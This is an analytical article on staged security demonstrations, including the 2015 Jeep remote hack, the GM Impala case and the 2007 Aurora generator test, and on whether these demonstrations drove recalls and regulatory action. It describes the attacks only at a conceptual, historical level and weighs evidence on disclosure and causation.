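# Staged security demonstrations and the industry and regulatory action that followed

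## What a staged security demonstration is and how to judge its effect

In a staged security demonstration, someone deliberately produces a hazard under controlled conditions to show others that it is real. Researchers have remotely taken control of a moving Jeep, engineers have wrecked a power generator in the Aurora test, and university teams have misled navigation receivers with false satellite signals (GPS spoofing). Others have staged demonstrations on medical devices, voting machines and web logins. The people who stage them usually want someone to act, such as a manufacturer, regulator or election office. Responses have ranged from a repair within days to no action for years.

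Staged demonstrations are older than computer security, and they can also be used to show that something is safe. In 1984 Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a diesel train at a hundred miles an hour into one of its flasks for carrying spent nuclear fuel, to show that the flask would hold. Collins and Pinch (2002), in *Crash!*, quote the board's chairman, Walter Marshall, as saying that the public would not take the experts' word for it and wanted to see it done. But one crash is evidence about one flask, at one speed and one angle. It is logically easier to demonstrate a security hazard, because a single success proves that the hazard is possible. That success gives no estimate of how likely an attack is, or of how many units in ordinary use are vulnerable to the same method.

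### Demonstrations, incidents, warnings and bug reports

A staged security demonstration lets people other than the maker's engineers see a hazard happen. A field incident is harm or misuse that happens in ordinary use. Unlike a demonstration, it has victims and gives some information about how often such harm occurs. A written warning describes the hazard, and the reader has to trust the description. A routine bug report goes privately to the maker's engineers, who can check it and repair the flaw without anyone else hearing of it. These categories overlap, since a bug report may include a working attack and a demonstration usually has a supporting technical paper.

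That appeal to an audience has earned the practice a derogatory name, "stunt hacking". Duo Security's *Strengthening the Signal in the Noise* defines it as hacking that uses drama to "make it real". Valsmith (2015), a security blogger, was more critical, describing a cycle in which the press and public work themselves into a frenzy while a security company hopes for sales leads. The complaint is partly fair, but drama may be what gets a flaw higher priority. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), written by a centre that has handled vulnerability reports since 1988, notes that a catchy brand name does not make a flaw more dangerous technically, but the attention can force makers to change their priorities.

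An imaginary insulin pump with a radio remote control illustrates the other terms. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to make a system do harm. In this pump, the flaw is that it obeys any radio command without checking who sent it. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw, such as a program that makes the pump deliver a dose its owner did not request. An exploit need not hurt anyone, and CERT/CC notes that it may only prove that the flaw exists. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) therefore counts public exploit code separately from real attacks. Many flaws are never attacked even though exploit code for them is public, and many attacks use unpublished code.

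Under coordinated disclosure, the person who found the flaw tells the pump's maker privately and publishes after a fix is released or a deadline passes, perhaps 90 days later. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything immediately, so attackers can read it too, and the maker may learn of the flaw at the same time as everyone else. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* gives the reasoning behind full disclosure: customers learn the full extent of the problem and can demand action, and other researchers can reproduce the result.

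An advisory is a notice that recommends action without requiring it, such as advice that patients switch off a pump's remote control. A recall is a formal campaign, under safety law, to repair, replace or withdraw a product already sold, as when the maker exchanges every affected pump. In the United States, a car recall follows when the manufacturer or the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), determines that a vehicle creates an unreasonable safety risk or fails minimum standards, according to NHTSA's *Vehicle Recalls*. The manufacturer must then repair the vehicle, replace it, refund the owner or, rarely, buy it back.

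### Would the fix have come anyway?

Suppose the maker repairs the pump a month after a researcher demonstrates the attack on a conference stage. The effect of the demonstration is the difference between what the maker did and what it would have done otherwise, and nobody can observe the latter. Makers also fix many flaws that nobody demonstrates. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) traced flaws from discovery to publication and found that the maker's fix came before public disclosure in 242 cases, or 77.56% of the sample. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites earlier research that found longer delays. In one analysis of 3,094 vulnerabilities, 26.4% still had no patch 30 days after disclosure. Among 1,396 reports about Python packages, 40.86% of the flaws were fixed only after disclosure, with a median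 delay of two months. So makers usually fix flaws anyway, but many fixes come late enough that a demonstration could speed them up.

In *Debating Full Disclosure* (2007), the cryptographer Schneier argued that publicity makes companies fix security flaws sooner. A flaw mostly hurts users, so the product's maker treats it as a public relations problem. By his account, companies used to ignore private reports, and when researchers announced flaws without details, the companies called them "theoretical". Companies began fixing flaws routinely only when researchers published the full details.

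This is an advocate's history, but it contains a prediction that others could test. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, used records from CERT/CC and the SecurityFocus database to estimate how disclosure affects the speed of patching. They found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The later journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, reports an increase of nearly two and a half times in the instantaneous probability of a release, meaning the chance at any given moment that a still-missing patch comes out. For example, a vendor with a steady 1% chance each day of releasing its patch would take 100 days on average. Raising that chance by 137%, to 2.37%, would cut the average to about 42 days.

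A study by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute seems to conflict with this finding. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, it covered 473 exploited vulnerabilities and found that releasing an exploit before a patch exists creates no sense of urgency among companies to fix the problem. The two findings may be compatible, because Arora and colleagues measured how quickly software makers released patches, whereas the Kenna study concerned the security of corporate networks, where somebody still has to install them. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026), a study of the most severe flaws, describes the same "last-mile" problem, in which faster disclosure does not necessarily bring faster repair. This research gives a reason to expect publicity to speed up software makers, but none of it separates the effect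 of a live demonstration from that of a written notice.

### Four tests

Four questions help to narrow down what a particular demonstration did:

1. What did the maker know beforehand?
2. Did a fix already exist?
3. Who acted next, and under what power?
4. What changed beyond the demonstrated exploit?

A maker's prior knowledge of a flaw can strengthen or weaken the case that the demonstration had an effect. If the maker had never heard of the flaw, the demonstration provided information. If the maker had known for a year and done nothing, the demonstration added pressure, and the case for an effect is stronger because knowing about the flaw had not been enough to prompt a repair. If the maker was halfway through a repair, the demonstration may have caused only brief embarrassment. FCA US (2015), Fiat Chrysler's American company, dated its own discovery of the Jeep flaw to January 2014, 18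 months before its recall, so judging the demonstration's effect in that case depends on what the company was doing in between.

If a fix was finished before a demonstration, the demonstration did not cause anyone to write it, though it may have changed the release date or persuaded more people to install the fix. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher waits until the fix is out before demonstrating the exploit publicly, which can make it look as if the demonstration had no effect. The relevant date is when the researcher privately showed the exploit to the maker's engineers, because the maker may have started work on the fix that day.

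After a demonstration, a manufacturer can act voluntarily, a regulator can investigate, and an election office can decertify a voting system, which means officially banning its use. Formal actions leave documents that can show what prompted them. When NHTSA opened its inquiry into the Jeep recall, it cited the public demonstration in its summary, which is better evidence of a causal link than a short gap between two dates.

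The extent of the change matters because "fixed" can describe either a narrow fix or an architectural one. A narrow fix blocks the demonstrated exploit but leaves the underlying design unchanged, for example by making the pump ignore one particular sequence of commands. An architectural fix removes or contains the whole class of flaw, for example by making the pump check the sender of every command. The extent of the change matters for new laws too. Political scientists study these laws in research on "focusing events", which are sudden, rare events that push a problem onto the government's agenda. The standard definition, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, take from Thomas Birkland, includes events that only reveal the possibility of future harm, so a staged demonstration can qualify. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law after such an event does not prove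 that policymakers learned anything. Many laws only give more money to existing programmes.

### The demonstrations that nobody remembers

People talk for years about demonstrations that led to a recall and forget those that led to nothing, so they lose the evidence of what the successful ones had that the others lacked.

*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows how badly this can mislead. Scholars had studied fast-growing economies such as South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, noticed that their governments all kept labour under tight control, and concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982. Within East Asia, where growth was unusually high, repression appeared to account for 56% of the variation in growth. Across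 the developing world, where slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often, it accounted for only 7%, and more repression went with slightly slower growth.

As with labour repression, even if every famous demonstration had a television crew present, that would not show that the cameras contributed to its success. Someone would also have to count how many of the failed demonstrations had a crew.

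Successful demonstrations can also go uncounted, as when a maker watches one in private and quietly repairs its product. CERT/CC points out that data on the results of keeping a flaw secret are hard to find because such flaws stay out of public view. Other demonstrations never took place. According to a 2026 Lawfare article, legal exposure discourages security researchers, and much of what they know about the danger is professional "folklore". In the study behind the article, *Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (2026), Park and Thomas set out to replace that folklore with researchers' actual experiences. Forgotten failures make demonstrations look more effective than they are, while silent repairs make them look less effective, and nobody can tell which error is larger without a count of both.

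Collecting failures is also useful only after deciding what counts as a failure. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, notes that arguments about such bias often get stuck on how to define the outcome and what to compare it with. For example, an advisory that few people followed is a success if the outcome of interest is a response from the regulator, but a failure if it is safer devices.

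### What each kind of evidence can show

Dated records from companies and regulators establish the order of events, which is most of what is needed to tell whether a flaw was already known and whether a fix already existed. But many of the dates show when paperwork was done, not when the events it describes happened. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, examined public records for 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They found a disclosure date for 98% and evidence of a patch for 15.7%. They found no public date for when any of the flaws was reported to its maker. Of the exploitation dates, 1,041 fell on days when a catalogue listed or imported a batch of flaws, so they reflect when the catalogue was updated rather than when the attacks occurred. A company's own chronology can fill such gaps, though the company wrote it with a regulator in mind.

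In a paired comparison, researchers compare two similar flaws to learn why one drew a response and the other did not. This holds many factors constant, but the result depends heavily on the choice of pair. Gisselquist notes in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* that the literature tends to assume a known population from which to select cases systematically. Security demonstrations have no such register. When Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) compared methods of case selection, the best method's average estimate was almost a hundred times closer to the true effect than the worst one's. A pair can suggest that a factor such as legal power made the difference, but it cannot rule out another factor that also differed.

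Audits show whether a promised repair was in place at the sites visited on the day of the visit, but they seldom show why. If a second team repeats an old demonstration and it still works, the earlier one did not produce a lasting fix for that product, though it may have changed others. Repetition may also have its own effect, since DeLeo and colleagues report that accumulated experience opens the way to policy change and single events usually do not. When the same demonstration reaches officials with different powers, comparing their jurisdictions comes close to a natural experiment, but the cases are not fully independent because the officials also watch one another.

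Measured adoption, such as the share of websites that encrypt their connections, shows how large a change was and when it happened. But if adoption was already rising before the demonstration, it would have kept rising without it. Demonstrations that failed to bring change prove that a demonstration is not enough by itself, but they don't show what else was needed. Court records can contain information that companies and researchers would never have volunteered, including sworn accounts of who knew what and when, but they cover only disputes that went to court.

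## Remote car hacks of 2010 and 2015: similar flaws, different responses

In spring 2010, researchers from the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego privately told General Motors (GM) that they could take over one of its cars through its built-in phone connection. GM took almost five years to protect the cars already on the road. In July 2015, two other researchers did much the same to a Jeep in public, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles two days after the magazine Wired published the story. Wired, which later uncovered the GM case, offered the contrast as a possible lesson for hackers who keep their attacks secret. That lesson is partly right, but the cases also differed in other ways. By July 2015, Fiat Chrysler had known of its flaw for 18 months and had already written much of the repair.

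### How a car's radio can reach its brakes

A modern car contains dozens of small computers, called electronic control units, that control functions such as braking, the engine and the door locks. They send each other messages over shared wiring, usually a Controller Area Network, or CAN bus. Any unit on the bus can send messages to the others, and the receiving unit may have no good way to tell which unit sent a message. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) describe flooding a Toyota Prius's bus with false commands to brake for a collision. The genuine system kept reporting that no braking was needed, but the brake computer acted on whichever message arrived more often.

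Shared wiring lets a car raise the radio's volume as it speeds up, or tighten the seat belts when a crash seems likely. Many cars also have a telematics unit, a computer with a built-in mobile phone that can call for help after an accident or let the manufacturer disable a stolen car. To do this, the unit must be connected to both the mobile network and the car's wiring, so an attacker who takes it over by phone can send messages to the brakes as if from inside the car.

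Manufacturers usually divide a car's wiring into several buses. Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues report in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (2011) that the reasons had often been bandwidth and ease of assembly, according to people in the industry who corrected the university researchers' 2010 assumption that the division was a safety barrier. Some units also sit on two buses and pass messages between them, so an attacker on the entertainment side can reach the brakes by reprogramming one of these units. In the car that the team studied, the telematics unit connected to every bus anyway.

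Valasek and Miller got into the Jeep through its radio, a touch-screen system called Uconnect with its own connection to the Sprint mobile network. The radio was connected to both of the car's data buses, one of which carried messages for the brakes, steering and engine. Its main processor could not send those messages, so they first had to replace the software on a second chip that could. But most control units ignore the commands mechanics use for testing when the car is moving faster than about 5 to 10 miles an hour, so the researchers could disable the brakes or turn the steering wheel only at low speed.

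### GM's unnamed car

Koscher, Savage and colleagues at the two universities reported in their first paper, in May 2010, that a computer plugged into a car's internal network could falsify the speedometer, stop the engine, and apply or release individual brakes whatever the driver did. Critics objected that anyone who could get inside a car could just as well cut the brake lines. Checkoway and colleagues, largely the same team, called this criticism justifiable and devoted their second paper to answering it.

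The researchers found several ways into the car that did not require an attacker to touch it: a doctored music CD, a diagnostic tool that mechanics use, Bluetooth, and a phone call. Each gave them complete control of the car's systems. For the phone attack, they called the car and played a recording that contained the malicious code, which worked even from an iPod held up to an office telephone. They also made two cars more than 1,000 miles apart respond to the same command, which for safety only made the audio systems chime. In another test, they remotely unlocked a car, started it and released the gear lock, and an accomplice drove it back and forth.

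Checkoway and colleagues described the car only as a moderately priced sedan, of which the maker had built between 100,000 and 200,000 that year. For most of the five years from 2010 to 2015, drivers had no indication of which manufacturer's car it was. In 2015, Valasek and Miller wrote that they believed it was a 2009 Chevrolet Malibu. Later that year, Wired identified it as a 2009 Chevrolet Impala with GM's OnStar telematics system, and UC San Diego now names the Impala too.

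According to Wired, the researchers told GM and the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, about the attack in spring 2010 and gave the working code only to GM. They ended their 2011 paper by saying that many of the flaws had been or would soon be addressed. GM repaired the flaws in later versions of OnStar but was much slower to protect the eighth-generation units already in customers' cars. Checkoway estimated that there were at least two million of these units, and probably several million.

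GM first tried to stop the attack in 2011 by having its carrier, Verizon, block data connections from OnStar units to any computer that GM had not approved. The researchers soon found that the block failed about once in every 10 or 12 times they restarted the Impala, for reasons they never fully understood. An attacker could have dialled thousands of cars to find the unprotected ones. GM adjusted the block after the researchers warned it, but the attack still worked when they showed it to a public television crew in 2012 and to *60 Minutes* in late 2014.

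From November 2014 into early 2015, GM silently sent new software to the old units over Verizon's network, which finally stopped the attack. The remote update surprised the researchers, who had thought each owner would have to visit a dealer. Jeff Massimilla, GM's head of product cybersecurity, told Wired that the company had found a way to send updates to a system "not necessarily designed to do so". He also admitted that in 2010 GM had lacked the right organisation to deal with the problem.

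The researchers were fairly forgiving about the delay. Stefan Savage, who led the San Diego team, said the whole industry lacked the means to respond to a security flaw or update its cars. According to the 2011 paper, one reason was that carmakers bought software the way they bought mechanical parts, by sending a supplier a specification, and often never saw the source code. Almost all the flaws the team found occurred where code from different companies met, which no single company could easily check.

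### What Fiat Chrysler knew, and when

The Jeep case is much better documented. Fiat Chrysler's U.S. subsidiary, FCA US, had to give NHTSA a dated history of the flaw, and Valasek and Miller published a list of what they told the company. The table combines both accounts and adds some dates from NHTSA.

| Date | The researchers | Fiat Chrysler, its carrier and NHTSA |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | | An outside firm's security test finds the radio's open port, and the supplier starts work on improvements |
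| July 2014 | | New 2015 models start to get radios with the port closed and a stricter firewall |
| October 2014 | Tell Fiat Chrysler that a service inside the radio is exposed | |
| January 2015 | | Short-range wireless fixes go into new cars |
| March 2015 | Say that they can send commands to the car's internal network, and that they will present the work in August | |
| May 2015 | Say that the exposed service is reachable by mobile network as well as Wi-Fi | |
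| 14–16 July 2015 | | Fiat Chrysler approves a free update for cars already sold, tells NHTSA and releases it |
| 20 July 2015 | NHTSA receives their paper | |
| 21 July 2015 | Wired publishes the demonstration | NHTSA asks for a recall |
| 22–23 July 2015 | | Sprint tests a block on the port in one market, then applies it nationwide; Fiat Chrysler files the recall |

FCA US's July history left out everything in the middle column except for a remark that the flaw had appeared only "in a research setting". Its second history, from August, added the researchers' surnames in brackets after that remark. Someone who read only the company's version would think that an orderly 18-month engineering project had finished, by coincidence, in the week the article was published.

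The company also disputed how much it had known. Its spokesman told Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, that it had not known the "precise means" of the attack before July. The researchers said they had described the main steps, including the mobile connection, by May. Both accounts may be true if the company meant the complete attack, which the researchers set out in the paper they circulated in July. But the company did not need to know the complete attack to close the port, and its supplier had been closing it in new cars for a year.

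Cars already sold got no update in that year, and this is the part of the delay that the demonstration most plausibly ended. Fiat Chrysler said it contacted NHTSA after the researchers told it they planned to publicise the flaw, and it released the update about three weeks before their conference talk. The approaching talk probably set the date. However, the update combined all the factory improvements, and the last of those was ready only in July 2015, so the company may have been waiting for it.

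The update came out five days before the Wired article, so the article cannot have prompted it. The legal form of the repair changed on the day the article was published. Fiat Chrysler had planned a free update under an extended warranty, with a bulletin to dealers and a letter to every affected owner, but NHTSA asked it to run a safety recall instead. The agency had been talking to the company for six days and had received the researchers' paper the day before, so it might have asked for a recall even if Wired had published nothing. The recall added an official count of repairs and a USB drive mailed to every owner. NHTSA also started an inquiry into whether the repair worked.

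Sprint's block did more for safety than either the recall or the update because it removed the long-range danger for nearly everyone at once, without owners having to do anything. The nationwide block came two days after the article and 18 months after Fiat Chrysler learned of the open port. FCA US gave no date for its request to Sprint, so the plan may have existed before the article. Still, it is hard to see what else Fiat Chrysler was waiting for, since neither the block nor the test in one market required new software in the cars.

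Sources give different dates for the block. The recall form gives 22 July, FCA US's history puts a test on the 22nd and the national rollout on the 23rd, and Valasek and Miller give the 24th. The company's history is more detailed and probably right, and the others may have recorded the test or the announcement. A copy of the recall notice, *NHTSA Recall #15V461000*, warns that the block might not have reached every vehicle.

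Fiat Chrysler never accepted that the flaw was legally a defect. It wrote on the recall form, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), that it had not determined that a defect existed and was acting "in the interest of protecting its customers". But it wrote in its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, that it "has decided that a defect, which relates to motor vehicle safety, exists". Fiat Chrysler cited the vehicle safety act as its reason for sending the letter, so the wording may be a legal formula rather than a change of mind. The difference mattered because, as Claims Journal explains, a carmaker must tell NHTSA within five days of discovering a flaw that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. If the open port was such a flaw, Fiat Chrysler was almost a year and a half late.

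The form also lists "physical access to a subject vehicle" as a requirement for an attack. This seems to contradict the demonstration unless it refers to preparation. The researchers had to buy a Jeep and study it for months, but they could then attack other people's cars without going near them.

### How many owners got the repair?

In the week of the article, Fiat Chrysler would not tell Fortune (2015) how many owners had received the update. The recall then required the company to report the number to the regulator every quarter. The percentages below are the number of vehicles in the "remedied" column divided by the number recalled. The main figures are from NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017). For comparison, the table includes a small companion recall of 7,810 Jeep Renegades with the same radio, from NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-508* (2016), and Fiat Chrysler's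 recall of about four million vehicles whose airbags could rupture, from NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-313* (2016).

| Reporting quarter | Radio recall | Renegade radio recall | Airbag recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, third | 37.9% | 19.2% | 7.5% |
| 2015, fourth | 68.3% | 68.3% | 14.5% |
| 2016, first | 74.7% | 75.6% | 18.9% |
| 2016, second | 80.1% | 81.7% | 26.2% |
| 2016, third | 96.0% | 96.2% | 30.3% |
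| 2016, fourth | 98.2% | | |
| 2017, first | 98.6% | | |

In its first report, the company counted 537,305 repairs among 1,416,376 vehicles (38%), and in its last, 1,397,612 among 1,416,832 (99%). The airbag recall had far lower completion rates, even though its letters went out more than two months earlier. Owners could update the radio at home with a USB drive, while airbags had to be replaced by a dealer, so the difference probably reflects the kind of repair at least as much as owners' alarm at the famous demonstration.

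A more awkward problem with the count is that owners could install the update themselves. FCA's *Radio Security Vulnerability*, another letter to owners, offered three ways to get it: download it, visit a dealer, or wait for a USB drive in the post. A dealer can report a finished repair, but the company would need some other way of knowing whether an owner had used the drive. NHTSA defines "remedied" vehicles as those that the company has repaired, inspected and found not to need repair, or returned to inventory. That definition does not make clear whether sending an owner a drive counted.

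There is some reason to doubt the figures. In the third quarter of 2016 the total rose by 225,123 vehicles, about three times the previous quarter's rise, and the figure for the Renegade recall jumped at the same time. A sudden rush of owners a year after the article is unlikely, but a new mailing or a change in counting could have affected both recalls at once. The company also kept lowering its count of scrapped, stolen or exported vehicles, from 7,603 to 2,117. Few scrapped cars return to the road, so the company must have been moving vehicles between categories.

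The final figure of 98.6% may be right, but it is probably best to treat it as an upper limit on the share of cars with the new software, and the 80.1% from mid-2016 as a more cautious estimate that could also include unused drives. (The 98.79% on the copy of NHTSA's recall notice uses the same count of repairs but subtracts the 2,117 lost vehicles from the total.) Sprint's block makes the uncertainty matter less than it would in most recalls. Fiat Chrysler told NHTSA that the remaining danger was an attack from within about 30 metres on the roughly 3% of owners who paid for the car's Wi-Fi hotspot. Valasek and Miller agreed that an attacker would now have to be close by, but added a second route, through a small mobile base station placed near the car.

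### The regulator's follow-up

NHTSA opened an inquiry on 24 July, the day after the filing, and closed it on 5 January 2016. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), investigators set out to learn which vehicles had the flaw, whether the repair worked, whether the cars had other security flaws, and whether the radio's supplier, Harman, had provided similar units for other vehicles. On 3 August 2015, Fiat Chrysler confirmed that the Jeep Renegade also had the flaw, which it had not known when it filed the first recall. Sprint's block had already covered those cars by accident.

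The investigators looked for victims but could not confirm any. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016), the closing report, counts 30 complaints from owners who thought hackers were, or might be, responsible for thefts or odd behaviour. Most concerned the radio, navigation or air conditioning. Three owners reported a stalled engine and one reported a car accelerating by itself, but nobody described the steering and braking effects that the researchers had produced. Twenty-six of the 30 complaints arrived after the article. Owners had a new explanation for a faulty radio after the demonstration, so a rise in complaints after a famous hack is poor evidence of real attacks.

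The inquiry did reveal further repairs. Outside security testing found more vulnerabilities, which Sprint or Fiat Chrysler then fixed, and the short-range wireless route was closed on 27 July. NHTSA concluded that the remedies appeared to have removed the flaws that might let a remote attacker affect control of the car. It added that closing the inquiry was not a finding that no safety defect existed, so its disagreement with Fiat Chrysler remained unresolved.

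### Why the responses differed

The two attacks had similar results, and CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015) refers readers to the 2011 university paper as similar research. The flaws were less alike. Fiat Chrysler's main problem was a port left open by mistake, which a carrier could block and a small software change could close. The attack on the Impala combined several programming errors with the phone line that OnStar used for emergency calls. GM could hardly switch that line off, so some of its delay was because its problem was harder to fix.

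The contrast is also smaller when both responses are measured from the day each company learned of the flaw. Fiat Chrysler took 18 months to protect cars already sold. GM took about four and a half years to begin its final fix, but it had its first network block in place some time in 2011, roughly seven to twenty-one months after the private notice. GM may have taken that first step as quickly as Fiat Chrysler did. But its block was incomplete, and for three more years only a small circle of people could complain about it.

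One popular explanation for Fiat Chrysler's response is that Miller and Valasek attacked an ordinary car from a distance. This removed an excuse the industry had used to dismiss their earlier work. In 2013 the pair had taken control of a Toyota Prius and a Ford Escape, named both, published the commands they used and invited a reporter along. The industry dismissed the result because they had used a cable. Toyota said that it focused on preventing wireless attacks and that its systems were "robust and secure". Miller told *Scientific American*, in *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*, that this dismissal was why the pair decided to show that they could do it remotely. IC3's *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, a later public warning from the FBI's internet crime centre, specified that the researchers' car was unaltered and came straight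 from a dealer.

But the academics had attacked an unaltered car remotely in 2011, and no recall followed. A remote attack may have been necessary for a recall, but it was clearly not enough. The same goes for press coverage. *The New York Times* covered the 2010 work, according to UC San Diego's *CNS Researchers Identify Potential Network Security Risks of Modern Automobiles*, and Checkoway and colleagues cite reports by the BBC and others, but the coverage didn't name the make of car. The 2013 demonstration named the make and received press coverage, but it used a cable. The 2011 paper described a remote attack but didn't name the make. The Jeep demonstration was remote, named the make and received press coverage.

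GM already knew the hacked car was its own, so naming it publicly would have mattered mainly to other people. A Jeep owner who read Wired could ask a dealer for the update, and a reporter could ask Fiat Chrysler how many people had installed it. The name may also have mattered to the regulator. Wired reports that the academics told NHTSA about their attack in 2010, but also that Savage's team briefed many government agencies privately and took care not to reveal the make or model. Wired's account leaves open whether NHTSA knew the name. If it didn't, it had no manufacturer to ask for a recall. If it did, it knew about a remote attack on GM's cars for years without acting, and the public demonstration explains much more of the difference between 2010 and 2015.

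Miller told Wired that the academics' work "didn't have the impact we wanted to have", which was one reason he and Valasek chose a big public demonstration. The two cases are therefore not independent, because the quiet disclosure of 2010 partly caused the public one of 2015 and had given carmakers and regulators five years to get used to the idea of car hacking.

The strongest alternative to publicity as an explanation for the different responses is that Fiat Chrysler had a patch ready. By July 2015 it had the software, a way for owners to install it and a carrier that could close the port. GM had none of these in 2010, or thought it had none. If NHTSA had asked GM for a recall in the summer of 2010, GM would have had no tested repair to offer. Yet GM eventually updated the same units over the air, without replacing any hardware. It may have been able to find this method years earlier if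 it had looked harder, and public pressure can make a company look harder. The two explanations are therefore not fully separate.

Fiat Chrysler was also in an unusually weak position to refuse a recall. *Scientific American* reports that it was already in trouble with the government over 23 earlier recalls covering more than 11 million vehicles. Days after the radio recall, it agreed to a record $105 million penalty for its handling of recalls. In August it was offering some owners of older vehicles $100 prepaid cards, and others a buyback, to get the earlier recalls finished, according to FCA US's *Completion-Rate Incentives* (2015). While negotiating the penalty, the company had good reason to agree when the same regulator asked for another recall. NHTSA also had a motive to press for one, because government auditors had just criticised it for responding slowly to defects. A carmaker with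 a clean record might have argued for its voluntary update and perhaps won. The comparison with GM can't rule this out, and GM sent out its final fix in the months after Congress had questioned it over faulty ignition switches.

GM's later conduct suggests that time mattered too. On 29 July 2015, GM learned that a researcher could misuse its OnStar phone app. Claims Journal reports that GM had repaired its server by the next morning and the iPhone app later that day, before the researcher's planned conference talk. The repairs took two days, whereas GM had taken nearly five years to fix the 2010 flaw. An app is far easier to update than a computer inside a car, but GM now also had staff whose job was to respond. The researcher had announced the talk in advance, so it is unclear how much of GM's speed came from its preparation and how much from the public deadline.

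Other changes that people might credit to the Jeep hack began before the article. The two main American carmakers' associations announced a joint centre for sharing information about cyber threats on 14 July, a week before it appeared. Two senators introduced a car security bill on the day of the article, so they must have written it beforehand. But NHTSA's spokesman said that other manufacturers contacted the agency after the Jeep story to describe how they were checking their own cars, which is a more direct sign of influence on the rest of the industry.

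Despite the five-year delay, it is hard to say whether the academics should have named GM in 2010. Savage argued that any publicity could have helped criminals rebuild the attack while GM had no way to protect its drivers. He has seen no evidence that anyone else found it during those years, though he concedes that a government's hackers could have used it unnoticed. Fiat Chrysler made a similar complaint about Miller and Valasek, who published some of their code, but NHTSA's inquiry found no confirmed attack on its cars either. The records show how fast each company acted, but with no known victims in either case, they don't show whether openness or secrecy kept drivers safer. Savage has since moved towards openness because he thinks carmakers can no longer claim ignorance. In August 2015, when his group showed that it could hijack cars through a device that insurers ask drivers to plug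 in, it named every company whose flaws it had used.

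## The Aurora generator test and the power industry's partial response

In the Aurora test of March 2007, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, wrecked a large diesel generator by remotely disconnecting it from the grid and reconnecting it at the wrong moments. Fiat Chrysler could protect most of its cars at once because a single phone company controlled the long-distance route to them, but protecting the American power grid required about 3,000 utilities to change settings or equipment at their own sites. For most of them, the official advice was voluntary. Eighteen months after the test, a committee chairman in Congress said that only two or three of the 30 utilities that federal regulators had examined had dealt with the problem adequately.

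### Why reconnecting out of step damages a generator

The voltage on the North American grid rises and falls 60 times a second (60 hertz, or Hz). A generator that feeds the grid has to match this rhythm, so that its voltage peaks when the grid's does. A circuit breaker, a heavy switch, connects the two. A protective relay, a small computer that monitors voltage and current, controls when the breaker opens and whether it can close. While the breaker is closed, the grid keeps the generator in step.

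When the breaker opens, the grid no longer holds the generator in step. The generator speeds up if it was producing more power than its remaining customers use, and slows down if it was producing less. If the breaker then closes while the two are out of step, the much larger grid abruptly forces the generator's heavy rotating parts back into line. *Common Questions and Answers Addressing the Aurora Vulnerability* (Zeller, 2011) describes the result as a surge of current and a violent twist on the shaft, which shortens the machine's life and can destroy it. Closing the breaker out of step can also damage motors and transformers on the same connection.

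Suppose the generator runs at a constant 61 Hz while the grid runs at 60. The generator gains one full cycle, or 360 degrees, every second, so in a quarter of a second it gains 90 degrees. One voltage is then at its peak as the other passes through zero. If the two voltages are equal in size, the voltage across the open breaker is 2 sin(δ/2) times the normal value, where δ is the angle between them. This is about 1.4 times normal at 90 degrees and reaches a maximum of twice normal at 180 degrees. In reality the frequency difference starts near zero and grows, but a steady rise from zero to 2 Hz over the same quarter of a second would also produce 90 degrees.

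The quarter of a second matters because ordinary generator protection takes about 15 cycles to act. Zeller explains that engineers build in much of this delay so that a brief disturbance does not cut off a healthy generator. Relays average several readings and wait a little before acting. A relay at the generator also compares only the voltages on the two sides of its own breaker. If a breaker further away opens, the generator and the network around it drift out of step with the rest of the grid together, and the relay measures no difference.

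### The test in Idaho

Joe Weiss, a control-system engineer who has campaigned on the problem since the test, writes in Control Global's *18 years later* (2025) that the laboratory wanted to show industry that a cyberattack could do as much damage as a physical one, because earlier demonstrations were not getting decision-makers' attention. Weiss told Congress in 2007 that the national laboratories had spent three or four years showing that they could open valves and breakers remotely. Engineers already knew that accidental out-of-step connections ruin machines, so causing one deliberately was a good way to produce a visible result. The laboratory damaged a small motor this way in 2006 and tested the diesel generator in March 2007.

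The video shows the machine jolting, pieces flying off the coupling between engine and generator, and smoke filling the room. Zeller counts more than a dozen jolts and cites reports that the twisting force reached five times its normal level. According to Weiss, the test damaged 14 of the engine's 16 cylinders and destroyed the coupling. The engine was beyond repair and was scrapped. The test took about three minutes, partly because the team stopped between jolts to assess the damage. It proved that an attacker could destroy a machine, but the surrounding grid showed no noticeable effect, so it did not prove that an attacker could cause a blackout.

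Andy Greenberg's book *Sandworm* puts the attack code at 30 lines, but Weiss disputes this and says the attack needed none. They could both be right if the 30 lines only timed ordinary switching commands and Weiss means that there was no malicious software inside the relay. In either case, the attack used the grid's own protective equipment to damage the generator.

### Was it a fair test?

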